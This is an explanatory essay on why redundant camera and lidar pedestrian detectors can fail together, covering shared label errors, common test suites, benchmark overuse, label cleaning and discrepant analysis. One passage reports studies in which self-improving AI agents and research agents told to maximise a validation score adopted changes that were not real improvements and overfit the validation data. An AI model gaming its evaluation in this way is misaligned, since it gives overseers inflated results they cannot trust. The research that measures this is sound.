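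How well people correct labels drafted by a model depends on how closely they look. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares the judgments of crowd workers and experts on ImageNet images whose labels a model had flagged as suspicious. Five workers saw each image with its existing label and the model's preferred alternative, and could choose either label, both or neither. Experts later judged the same images, spending 67 seconds on each, while the workers had spent 5. The workers chose the model's alternative for 24.7% of the images and the experts for 17.7%. The workers chose "neither" for 6.4% and the experts for 10.6%. Some of the workers' corrections had therefore replaced a wrong label with a wrong alternative from the model. The paper suggests that the experts knew better answers than the two labels they were shown.

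Penquitt and colleagues measured a similar effect by collecting votes on the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the average share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen items in COCO, 7.0 points in Pascal VOC and 6.1 in Cityscapes. There was no increase in KITTI. These suggestions came from other annotators instead of a model, and they concerned the class of an object that already had a box. Neither experiment tested the more dangerous case in which the model draws no box around a pedestrian.

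### How often test labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten test sets, the figure that Chambon and colleagues cite. The rates range from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. These are minimums because people checked only the labels that a model had flagged. The first estimate for ImageNet was 6%, but it rose to almost 20% after experts also examined a sample of unflagged images and found problems in 16% of them. In over half of these additional cases, the image showed two objects that could be labeled, so the existing label was incomplete but not false.

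The same paper is the usual source for the claim that larger models reproduce more label errors. On the ImageNet test images whose labels people had corrected, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original, wrong labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The models had not trained on these images, so they had not simply memorised the wrong labels.

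The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper suggests three possible causes without settling on one: errors in the training labels, repeated tuning against the validation set, and a greater sensitivity of large models to any change in the labels. The selection of images may also have contributed. An image could enter the corrected set only if a ResNet-50 had predicted a different label from the original and people then accepted that prediction. This almost guarantees that ResNet-50 does well on the corrected labels (it rose from 20th place to 2nd), and it probably favours the smaller model in the same family too.

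The 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues, the largest recent audit of driving data, was designed to find objects missing from the labels. Three annotators in turn placed a point on every object of a given class in an image, including doubtful ones. Others then drew the boxes, and at least eleven people voted on the class of each object. To check the result, experts searched 500 or 600 images from each data set for visible objects that the original or the new labels had missed.

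| Data set | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |

The high figure for KITTI includes everything in the "don't care" regions. The 2025 audit by Penquitt and colleagues covered only KITTI's pedestrians and found that at least 18% of them had no label or an inaccurate box. Several of the auditors worked for Quality Match, a company that checks labelled data for customers. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a smaller relabelling of 97 KITTI validation images, which raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. This 69% rise is close to the 72% rise in the validation images of the 2026 audit. The images that gained the most boxes showed dense traffic with many partly hidden vehicles.

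The new labels also contain errors. In KITTI, 849 of the original boxes had no counterpart in the new set, and human reviewers accepted 594 of these as real objects that the new annotators had overlooked. A relabelled test set is closer to the true state, but a project that uses one still needs to estimate how many objects are missing.

For a pair of channels, the kind of object that annotators miss matters as much as how often they miss objects. In all four data sets, the missing objects are mostly small, and many are partly hidden or in dense groups. Such objects are also hard for detectors, so annotators and detectors will tend to fail on the same cases even without a shared rule.

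Label errors in language-model benchmarks are easier to find than unlabeled pedestrians in images. In BigO(Bench), about one label in six differed from a human reviewer's judgment. Every question has a recorded answer, so a reviewer can find the errors by checking each answer, whereas finding an unlabeled pedestrian requires searching the image.

### The same errors in training and test labels

Cook and Klawa studied shared label errors directly by putting the same systematic mistakes into the training and test labels. With up to 25% of the labels wrong, their models still appeared to perform well, although their true performance had dropped. Their paper does not name the data set or the model, or describe the pattern of the errors. One of them works for the Training Data Project and the other for Figure Eight Federal, a labelling company, so both have an interest in the conclusion that label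 quality matters.

Part of the result is arithmetic, because a model that copied all the labels, including those wrong ones, would have a measured error rate of zero and a true error rate of 25%. The open question is how readily a network copies wrong labels that follow a rule, such as "no box for anyone behind a parked car".

Better evidence comes from the relabelled KITTI, where the differences between the two label sets arose in real labelling work. Penquitt and colleagues took three detectors of different design, trained them further on original KITTI labels, and scored them on other KITTI images against both the original and the new labels. They also scored Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, without further training on KITTI. The average precision scores count only new labels on which at least 80% of the votes agreed.

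| Detector | Trained on original KITTI labels | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

With the new labels, the three trained detectors lost between 39 and 51 points, while the outsider, Grounding DINO, gained 10. The best trained detector led the worst by 13 points on the original labels, but on the new labels all three were within one point of each other and behind Grounding DINO. A company that had chosen two of the trained detectors for their different designs would have had little warning of these losses from the original test.

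The researchers also trained the same three designs on the new labels. Scores on the new test labels rose by 28 to 34 points, and scores on the original test labels fell by 36 to 44. The detectors learned whichever convention they were trained on and scored higher when the test labels followed it.

Missing boxes explain only part of the drop. RT-DETR's score for large objects fell from 80.2 to 44.4, yet few large objects lacked a label. Over 7,000 of the new KITTI boxes overlap an original box only partially, so the two sets of annotators evidently drew boxes differently. The score also averages seven classes equally, so a rare class such as seated people, whose labels in the validation images went from 40 to 229, counts as much as cars. Some of these differences, such as whether a box should include the hidden half of a car, may have little to do with safety.

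Results on Cityscapes are consistent with this reading. Its original and new labels differ much less than KITTI's, and the same three designs scored slightly higher on the new ones (RT-DETR went from 38.2 to 42.5). The large drop on KITTI thus seems to depend on how much its original and new labels differ, since more complete labels do not always lower scores.

All of these detectors work on camera images, so the experiment does not cover a camera and lidar pair. The published scores are averages, and two detectors with equal averages can miss different objects. The new KITTI labels make it possible to count hidden joint failures directly, but someone would have to list the newly labelled pedestrians and record which detectors missed each one.

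## Using one test suite to correct, tune and accept both channels

Sharing test inputs can make two channels fail together even when every label is correct. Developers who test both channels on one set of inputs, or test suite, fix only the failures it reveals, so a failure that the suite misses in one channel is likely to survive in the other as well. Popov and Littlewood (2004) worked out the size of this effect for conventional programs in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

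### What a common suite adds to the joint failure rate

Popov and Littlewood treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a team might have written to the same requirements. Some share of those programs fails on a given input x. Two separately developed versions are independent draws, so before testing, the probability that both fail on x is that share squared. Eckhardt and Lee start from the same model.

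The test suite is also a random draw from all the suites that the testers' procedure might have produced. The model assumes that testers notice all failures on the suite and that developers then remove every fault that caused them without adding new ones, so the only uncertainty left is which inputs the suite contains.

Let p(x, t) be the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on x after testing with suite t, and let m(x) be the average of p(x, t) over all possible suites. If each version goes through its own independently drawn suite, both fail on x with probability m(x)². If both go through the same suite T, the probability is

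P(both fail on x) = m(x)² + Var[p(x, T)].

The variance measures how much a version's chance of failing on x varies with the suite the testers draw. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every suite leaves the same chance of failure, a condition Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic.

Suppose each version fails on a certain input with probability 0.1, and a suite exposes the fault half the time. After testing, each version fails with probability 0.05. With separate suites, both fail with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. With one common suite, both fail with probability 0.01 if the suite misses the fault, which happens half the time, so the overall probability is 0.005. The difference, 0.0025, is the variance term. If one version fails on this input after common testing, the suite must have missed the fault, so the other version still fails with probability 0.1.

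Sharing a suite raises the joint failure probability by a larger factor when the suite is better at exposing faults. If a suite exposes the fault nine times in ten, the joint failure probability is 0.0001 with separate suites and 0.001 with a common suite, which is ten times as high.

Popov and Littlewood average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, to get a failure rate for the whole system. This joint rate has three parts: the product of the two average failure rates, Eckhardt and Lee's variance of difficulty between inputs, and the average of the new variance term. The Eckhardt and Lee model therefore does not apply to two versions corrected with the same suite, because it assumes that the versions fail independently on each input.

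Popov and Littlewood note that acceptance testing of redundant software normally uses one suite for all versions. Sharing a suite creates dependence between the versions only when somebody acts on the results, either by fixing the failures or by building several candidates and keeping those that pass.

### Channels built by different methods

If the developers deliberately use different methods for the two versions, the extra term changes from a variance to a covariance between the versions' chances of failing after testing. It is negative if the suites that help one version most help the other least.

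For example, suppose a suite has room for only one kind of difficult scene, either low sun, which dazzles the camera, or heavy spray, which scatters the lidar's pulses. Half of the possible suites lead the developers to fix the camera channel's failure on a given input, and the other half lead them to fix the lidar channel's. With a common suite, they always fix one of the two, so the channels never fail together on that input. With separate suites and the same starting failure probabilities of 0.1, the joint failure probability is 0.0025.

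Popov and Littlewood doubt that such cases are common, since the same suites act on both versions. The covariance may also be positive for some inputs and negative for others, and they know of no general condition that determines the sign of the total. A company whose channels use different sensors therefore can't tell without measuring whether a common suite does harm.

### Bishop's pool of faults

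Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, counts faults instead of failures on single inputs. His model has a pool of possible mistakes, and each team makes mistake i with probability s(i), independently of the other team. The expected share of one version's faults that the other version also has is

β = Σ s(i)² / Σ s(i).

Suppose there are 1,000 possible faults and each team makes each of them with probability 1%. Each version then starts with 10 faults on average, the pair shares 0.1 of a fault, and β is 1%. Testing removes 90% of the faults from each version, leaving a fraction f of 10%. If it removes them in the same order from both versions, as a common suite would, each version keeps one fault on average, the pair shares 0.01, and β is still 1%. If each team removes a random 90% instead, each version again keeps one fault on average, but the pair shares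 only 0.001 and β falls to 0.1%, which is f times its old value. Bishop finds the same reduction when one team follows a fixed order and the other a random one.

The small case above behaves in the same way. Before testing, a version has a 10% chance of failing when the other has failed. That chance is still 10% after testing with a common suite, but falls to 5% after testing with separate suites. Common testing makes both versions more reliable, but the second is no more likely to work when the first fails.

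These results assume that the order in which testing removes mistakes is unrelated to how often teams make them. If testing removes the rare mistakes first, the remaining ones are those that many teams make, and β rises towards the largest s(i) in the pool. If it removes the common mistakes first, β falls towards the smallest s(i). Rare road scenes could raise β for learned detectors. Because the scenes are rare, the training data contain few of them, so both detectors are likely to get them wrong, and testers come across them late.

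Bishop also relates β to the gain from redundancy, R, which is the failure probability of one version divided by that of the pair. If q is the failure probability of one version, shared and unshared faults cause failures equally often, and unshared faults fail independently, then

R = 1 / (β + (1 − β)² q).

| One version fails once in | Gain if failures were independent | Gain if β is 1% |
|---|---|---|
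| 10 demands | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

The gain levels off at 1/β, which is 100 here. If developers debug both versions with the same test suite, β does not change, so further testing never raises this limit.

Bishop cites experiments on programming-contest entries that show a similar curve. The researchers took many programs for one problem, removed the least reliable ones step by step, and calculated the average gain from pairing those that remained. This gain rose as independence predicts, then levelled off at about 100. The result supports the ceiling but is little evidence of the order in which testing removes faults, because the researchers discarded whole programs instead of debugging them. Bishop says the predictions about test strategies still need experiments.

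### Running both suites on both versions

Testers who have prepared two suites don't have to give each version only one. For the small case, the options compare as follows.

| Testing | Each version fails on the input | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One suite, used for both versions | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Two suites, one per version | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Two suites, both run on both versions | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

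If fixing is perfect, running both suites on both versions never leaves more joint failures than testing each version with only its own suite, because any joint failure that survives both suites would also have survived one. It often leaves fewer. Suppose the first version fails on input x because of fault 1 and the second because of fault 2, while the first suite exposes only fault 2 and the second suite only fault 1. If each version is tested with only its own suite, both faults survive, but running both suites on both versions removes them.

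Popov and Littlewood claim that separate suites can match the merged one only if the second half of the testing finds nothing. This is slightly too strong. In the table, the second suite halves each version's failure rate, yet the joint failure rate is the same with separate suites as with the merged one, because only one fault is involved and both arrangements miss it under the same conditions.

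They conclude that testers should merge the suites if test cases are expensive to prepare and cheap to run, and give each version its own suite if running them is the main expense. They thought the second situation more realistic than the first for the software of the time, and a mixture of the two the most realistic. Perception systems are closer to the first. Recording and labelling street scenes is expensive, while running a finished detector on them costs little, so a company has a good reason to let both teams learn from every scene. But then it has no scenes left for an acceptance test.

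The benefit of a second suite also depends on how much it differs from the first. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that repeating one way of finding faults in a single program brings diminishing returns. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of missing each fault in one half of the faults and a 90% chance of missing each fault in the other half. One application misses 50% of the faults on average. Two applications miss 41%, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the faults left after the first are mostly those that the method is bad at finding. Following the first application with a different method that has the opposite strengths would leave 9%. A second month of recordings from the same routes is closer to repeating the first method than to using a different one.

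### Retraining, thresholds and model selection

Developers correct a learned channel mainly by retraining it on examples like those it got wrong, moving its confidence threshold, or replacing it with another trained model. None of these removes a fault as cleanly as models of fault removal assume. Retraining may not fix the failure that prompted it, and it changes parameters that affect all the channel's other outputs.

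Popov and Littlewood can still give bounds when fixing is imperfect, provided that it never introduces a new fault. Retraining can introduce new faults, because a change that corrects one output may spoil another, so the argument that a longer, merged suite can't hurt does not apply to it. Developers can look for new faults by re-running earlier tests, but this works well only if the tests are repeatable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report that their simulator tests of a golf cart were not repeatable, so a different result after a change to the system could have had another cause.

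The variance formula requires much weaker assumptions. It holds for any two channels whose failures are independent for a given input and test suite, even if the corrections are imperfect. Popov and Littlewood suggest that their approach could describe any kind of commonality, so the shared item T might be one clarification sent to all the teams. T could also be a shared training set, with p(x, t) as the probability that a network trained on data t fails on x.

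Real networks may not satisfy even this condition. Gottschalk and colleagues divided test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain two networks were about them. Failures were still correlated within the groups. The correlation was lowest among the most uncertain images, at 0.25 for handwritten characters and 0.23 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but statistical tests still ruled out independence. Images in the same group can differ in difficulty, though, so the result doesn't prove that the networks' failures are dependent for any single image.

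The variance result, the advantage of a merged suite and the gain from combining different fault-finding methods are therefore theorems about conventional programs. Bishop's results come from a model of faults in such programs, with partial support from experiments on them. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these results on a pair of learned channels, so nobody knows how large the variance term or β would be for a camera detector paired with a lidar detector.

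In a hypothetical example, the camera and lidar teams tune their detectors on the same held-back set of 10,000 people, of whom 50 appear at night. Each detector misses 10% of the people at night. Raising each detector's threshold removes many false alarms but increases its misses at night to 50%. That adds only 20 misses per detector among the 10,000 people, or 0.2 percentage points, and both teams accept it. Even if the detectors' errors at night are otherwise unrelated, the share of people at night whom both miss rises from 1% to 25%. Giving each team its own held-back set would not help if both sets contained equally few night scenes.

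### Scenes that the shared suite lacks

Using separate test suites reduces the risk of missing a scene by chance, but it doesn't help when a scene is missing because of how the testers collect scenes. If a scene occurs in one of every 10,000 recorded cases, a random suite of 10,000 cases has about a 37% chance of lacking it, and two independent suites of that size have about a 14% chance of both lacking it. Real suites are more likely to lack it, because consecutive frames from one drive show much the same thing.

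If the recording vehicles never go out at night, every suite lacks night scenes. The variance term for a night input is then zero, because all suites leave the same chance of failure. In the small case, both versions would fail with probability 0.01 whether the suites were common or separate. A low variance may therefore mean only that all the suites are equally ineffective for that input.

Bloomfield and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they tested their golf cart in a simulator and on rollers in a laboratory. The safety monitor relied on the lidar to cover the camera's blind spot, but in the laboratory the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance badly. The problem did not occur in the simulator. If the developers had corrected and accepted both channels in simulation alone, they would have had no reason to look for it.

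*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, makes a related point about tests that a builder writes for its own program. These tests cover the behaviour the builder had in mind, so they don't reveal what it overlooked.

A shared test suite can also be too small. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. As in the original, they accepted a program only if it passed 200 test cases, and 48 of 69 candidates did. They then ran the 48 on a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The average program failed 387 times in the million, and a program with that failure rate passes a 200-case test about 93% of the time. Passing the acceptance test was therefore weak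 evidence of each program's reliability and almost no evidence about joint failures. Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures to 131. Although AI models wrote the programs, they were conventional software, not machine-learning systems.

### Scoring many models on one test set

Each time developers choose a model by its score on a test set, they favour models that happen to suit those cases, and the winning score becomes slightly too high. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. With n test cases and k models fixed in advance, all the scores lie within roughly √(log k / n) of the true values. If developers use earlier scores to design later models, the error can grow to roughly √(k / n). Ignoring constants, 100 models and 10,000 cases give an error of about 2 percentage points when the models are fixed in advance and up to about 10 when they are not.

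The damage in practice is usually much smaller. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, then picked the best one using a validation set and the best one using the test set. For CIFAR-10, picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in almost half of the runs both methods picked the same model. On a small language task the gain was 1 to 1.6 points. Rankings barely changed. They point out that random search is a weak way of exploiting a test set, and that they studied single searches, while many groups use a real benchmark for years.

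*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that models resemble each other so much that trying many of them gives few new chances to fit the test set by luck. This similarity also weakens redundancy, because the models tend to fail on the same images. The paper compared 66 models on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. These figures imply that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 69% of the time, and that their errors have a correlation of about 0.59, very close to what Gottschalk and colleagues found for object detectors. All 66 models got the same 4.7% of the images wrong, though some of those images probably have wrong labels.

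Models picked from one automated search can also make many of the same errors. Mania and colleagues took 20 random configurations from a search on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Pairs of these models agreed 97.5% of the time, which implies that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 61% of the time, and that their errors have a correlation of about 0.60. Detectors that use different sensors may be less alike. The study doesn't establish why the models are similar, so its figures can't separate the effect of a shared test set from that of shared training data.

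Reassuring results about accuracy also do not extend to joint failures, which are much rarer. An error of 0.1 percentage points is harmless on a leaderboard, but it amounts to 1,000 failures in a million cases. Suppose a company has 50 equally good candidate pairs of detectors and 100,000 test cases, on which each detector is expected to miss 1,000 cases and each pair to miss 10 jointly. If the counts vary independently, the best of 50 detectors will show about 930 misses, 7% below the expected number. The best of the 50 pairs will typically show 4 joint misses, 60% below the expected number. Both errors would be smaller if the candidates were similar, but similar detectors make a poor redundant pair.

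Detailed feedback increases the risk. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that when a benchmark covers several criteria and users may weight them as they like, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the √k scale of general adaptive reuse. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, trying to produce a model that ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data. On average, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials with feedback on individual tasks and in 49% with feedback on one overall score. They leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. Safety teams need results broken down by darkness, rain and distance, but the risk increases if developers use those detailed results for tuning.

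Automated development increases the number of attempts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested methods in which AI agents modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed evaluation set. Even with 10,000 evaluation cases, one existing method adopted 71 changes that were not real improvements. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little overfitting when AI research agents worked under neutral instructions. When the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

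Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. The agents performed as well as they did with full scores, and the restriction yields a mathematical guarantee. With 5,000 validation cases and at most 50 attempts, the validation error of the seventh model to beat the previous best is within 4.7 percentage points of its true error, with 95% confidence. This guarantee is useful for comparing classifiers, but it cannot support a claim about joint failures that happen once in 10,000 cases. For that, a company needs an acceptance set that nobody has used for development.

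## Checks that rely on agreement between channels and labels

Rechecking every label in an acceptance set takes about as much work as making the labels did. Testers therefore prefer to recheck only a few suspicious cases, which they usually find by looking for disagreement. They can compare the two channels with each other, review the labels that differ from a model's output, or retest only the samples on which two tests conflict. Some also calculate error rates from how often several sources agree. None of these checks can detect a mistake that all the compared sources share.

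In the running example, the camera detector, the lidar detector and the label each give an answer for 100,000 cases. Every case contains a person, and the answers fall into five groups.

| Camera detector | Lidar detector | Label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | person | person | 97,814 |
| nobody | person | person | 988 |
| person | nobody | person | 988 |
| nobody | nobody | person | 10 |
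| nobody | nobody | nobody | 200 |

The 200 cases in the bottom row are the half-hidden people whom the labelling guideline leaves out. The channels and the label all agree in 98,014 cases (the top and bottom rows combined) and conflict in the other 1,986.

### Comparing the two channels with each other

In back-to-back testing, testers run both channels on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one channel is wrong. The method is inexpensive, and because it needs no labels, it works on any amount of recorded data and labelling errors cannot affect it.

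Popov and Littlewood analysed back-to-back testing in the same paper as common test suites. In their worst case, two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong output, so comparing outputs reveals only the inputs on which exactly one version fails. The pair was already safe on those inputs. If the corrections affect nothing else, they improve both versions without improving the pair.

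The running example is such a case. Back-to-back testing finds the 1,976 cases in the second and third rows. Suppose the developers correct all of them without changing any other output. Each detector's true number of misses drops from 1,198 to 210, almost a sixfold improvement. The pair still misses the same 210 people, and every remaining miss is shared by both detectors.

The worst case, in which joint errors always match, is a pessimistic assumption for conventional programs because two programs that calculate a number can get it wrong in different ways. But two detectors that can only answer "person" or "nobody" always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Richer outputs help a little. If both detectors report a pedestrian but one places her three metres too far away, comparing the positions will show the discrepancy, though this check can't catch a pedestrian whom both detectors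 miss.

Corrections sometimes improve results on cases beyond those that prompted them. Retraining the camera detector on people whom only the lidar detector found may also help it find some people whom both had missed. The developers can't determine from the comparison whether this has happened, because a person whom both detectors still miss produces the same result as an empty stretch of road.

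### Reviewing the labels that a model disputes

Label cleaning looks for examples where a model's predictions conflict with the labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used confident learning, a common label-cleaning method, to select the images that crowd workers then checked.

1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all parts but one, and let it predict the part left out. Repeat this until every case has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, one per class.
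2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all the cases that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold, a measure of how confident the model usually is about that class.
3. Compare each case's probabilities with the thresholds. If the probability of a class reaches its threshold, presume that the case belongs to that class. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one, and if none does, leave the case out of the count.
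4. Enter the counts in a table, with the existing label down the side and the presumed true class across the top. Cases off the diagonal are suspected label errors. Scaled to match the number of cases with each label, the table estimates how often annotators confuse one class with another.
5. Delete the suspects, or rank them by how improbable the existing label is according to the model and send them to human reviewers.

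Suppose the thresholds are 0.95 for "person" and 0.97 for "nobody". A tired annotator misses a man in plain view and labels the case "nobody". The model gives "person" a probability of 0.98, which is above the threshold, so the case goes to the reviewers. The case of the woman between the two vans is also labelled "nobody", but there the model gives "nobody" a probability of 0.99, so the case lands on the diagonal and counts as correctly labelled.

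The first step stops the model from memorising individual wrong labels, but the model can still learn a wrong rule, since half-hidden people have no boxes in any part of the data. Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. Mistakes by tired annotators fit this assumption fairly well. A visibility limit violates it, because everyone below the limit gets the wrong label and everyone above it gets the right one.

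If the company uses its two detectors as the cleaning models, the reviewers receive at most the 1,986 cases in the middle three rows of the table. They find a person in every one and confirm every label. The company could truthfully write in its safety case that experts reviewed all the disputed labels and found no errors. But the experts would have reviewed at most 2% of the acceptance set, selected by the detectors' own mistakes, and none of the 200 wrong labels elsewhere.

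The best argument for label cleaning is that it only has to catch enough cases of one kind for someone to recognise the kind. In the milder version of the example, where each detector independently misses 90% of the 200 people, the two detectors together find 38 of them. A reviewer who opens those 38 disputed cases and sees a half-hidden pedestrian in each should start to suspect that the labelling guideline is at fault. But the company has to ask the reviewer whether a person was there. If it asks only whether the label follows the guideline, the reviewer will close all 38 cases as false alarms, and will be right by that standard.

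A cleaning model trained on someone else's labels is more likely than the channels to disagree with the project's own labeling rules. Grounding DINO, the outside model in the KITTI comparison, scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so its disagreements with the old labels would probably have been informative. But an outside model may miss the same difficult people, and nobody reviews the cases where it agrees with the label, although experts found problems in many such cases on ImageNet.

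### Retesting only the samples in conflict

Medical laboratories ran into this problem when new DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia proved more sensitive than cell culture, the usual reference. Many samples that were positive on the new test and negative on culture came from infected people. The popular remedy was discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. The laboratory runs both tests on every sample and runs a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. If the third test contradicts the reference, the laboratory changes the reference result, then recalculates the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

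The chlamydia study that Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed shows the effect. Culture was positive for 23 people, and the new test caught 20 of them, a sensitivity of 87.0%. The two tests conflicted on ten people. The third test sided with the new one on five of the ten, and this raised the sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 92.3%. Adding the two infections that both tests had missed makes it 24 out of 28, or 85.7%, which is lower than the estimate the laboratory started with. (Alonzo and Pepe's own estimate, given earlier, is lower still because they count everyone with a positive culture as infected.)

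Discrepant analysis can only improve the new test's apparent agreement with the reference, because it can move a sample from conflict to agreement but never the reverse. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that tossing a coin to settle the conflicts would also improve it. To illustrate the problem, the guidance uses an invented study of 220 people, 51 of them ill. The new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 people, but both are wrong on 7 of those, missing 6 ill people and flagging 1 healthy person.

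| How the new test's sensitivity is calculated | Result |
|---|---|
| Against the imperfect comparison test | 40 of 44 (90.9%) |
| After discrepant analysis with a perfect third test | 45 of 46 (97.8%) |
| Against the true state of all 220 people | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |

The third test in this example makes no mistakes at all, and the estimate still moves away from the truth.

Statisticians argued about the size of the bias for several years. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) reports that the method usually makes a test look better than it is, and that the size of the bias depends on the share of abnormal samples. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone, but that the accuracy of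 the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100%. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed their claim about specificity. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, used a hypothetical set of 1,000 samples. According to Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, this showed that the method can raise the estimates "markedly and inappropriately". Hawkins and colleagues say that either the corrected or the uncorrected estimate may be closer to the truth, depending on the case.

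Discrepant analysis is weakest at measuring sensitivity, which is the more important of the two measures for pedestrian detection. Suppose the company applies the method to its camera detector, which conflicts with the label in 998 cases. A perfect third party finds a person in all of them and upholds every label, so the measured sensitivity stays at 99.0%, although the true figure is 98.8%.

The result is worse if the third party shares the detector's errors, which Alonzo and Pepe single out as a concern. If the company uses the lidar detector to settle the 998 conflicts, the lidar output matches the label in 988 cases and the camera detector's output in the other 10. The company then changes those 10 correct labels to "nobody". Those cases were the only joint failures the test had recorded, so the recorded count falls to zero.

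The FDA advises reporting the original table of results and listing any retests of the disputed samples separately, without using them to revise the table. To estimate sensitivity and specificity without bias, the laboratory has to use the best available method of establishing the true state as the third test, and apply it to at least some of the samples on which the first two tests agreed. If the comparison test is not the best available method, the FDA recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" in place of sensitivity and specificity. The same wording would suit a safety case. A detector scored against the company's labels has shown 99.0% agreement with those labels, which does not establish that it finds 99.0% of people.

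Laboratories have been slow to abandon the method. In *Author's Reply*, McAdam (2001) was disappointed to learn how often others still used it, after a letter to the same journal reported versions of it in at least 9 of 19 abstracts. Later evaluations of chlamydia tests also use it. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, the researchers did no further testing when the new test and the reference agreed. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine samples after DNA sequencing resolved the conflicting results.

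### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, calculate that proving a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours for automated vehicles would take about two billion hours of test driving without a fatal accident. They also list the effort of collecting reference truth among the main obstacles to proving that perception is reliable. They describe a learning method that avoids the need for reference truth by estimating each sensor's error rate from the overlap between redundant sensors.

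Agreement can reveal error rates if the errors are independent given the true state, because the true state is then the only thing that makes the answers go together. Take three parties that each answer yes or no. Let π be the share of cases that contain a person, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be each party's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. The covariance between the answers of parties 1 and 2, which measures how far they move together, is then

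C₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂,

and C₁₃ and C₂₃ have the same form. If M is the average product of the three parties' deviations from their own mean answers, then

M = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

A tester can calculate M and the covariances from the answers alone. Dividing M² by the product of the three covariances cancels every d, and what remains can be solved for π:

π = ½ [1 ± M / √(M² + 4C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃)].

The covariances then give the three values of d, and each party's mean answer gives its sensitivity and specificity. The calculation uses all seven numbers that three parties supply, so none are left to check the assumption of independence.

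The ± sign produces two mirror-image solutions, because the answers would look the same if people and empty road changed places and every party were mostly wrong. The tester picks the solution in which the parties are mostly right. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) derive an exact solution of this kind in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*. The solution needs only eight counts, one for each way three classifiers can vote.

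In the running example, the formula gives π = 0.998 or 0.002. Under the first solution, 99,800 cases contain a person, each detector finds 99% of them, and the label is never wrong. This solution reproduces all five rows of the table exactly. It also implies that the other 200 cases contain no person, and that the detectors jointly miss 10 people instead of 210.

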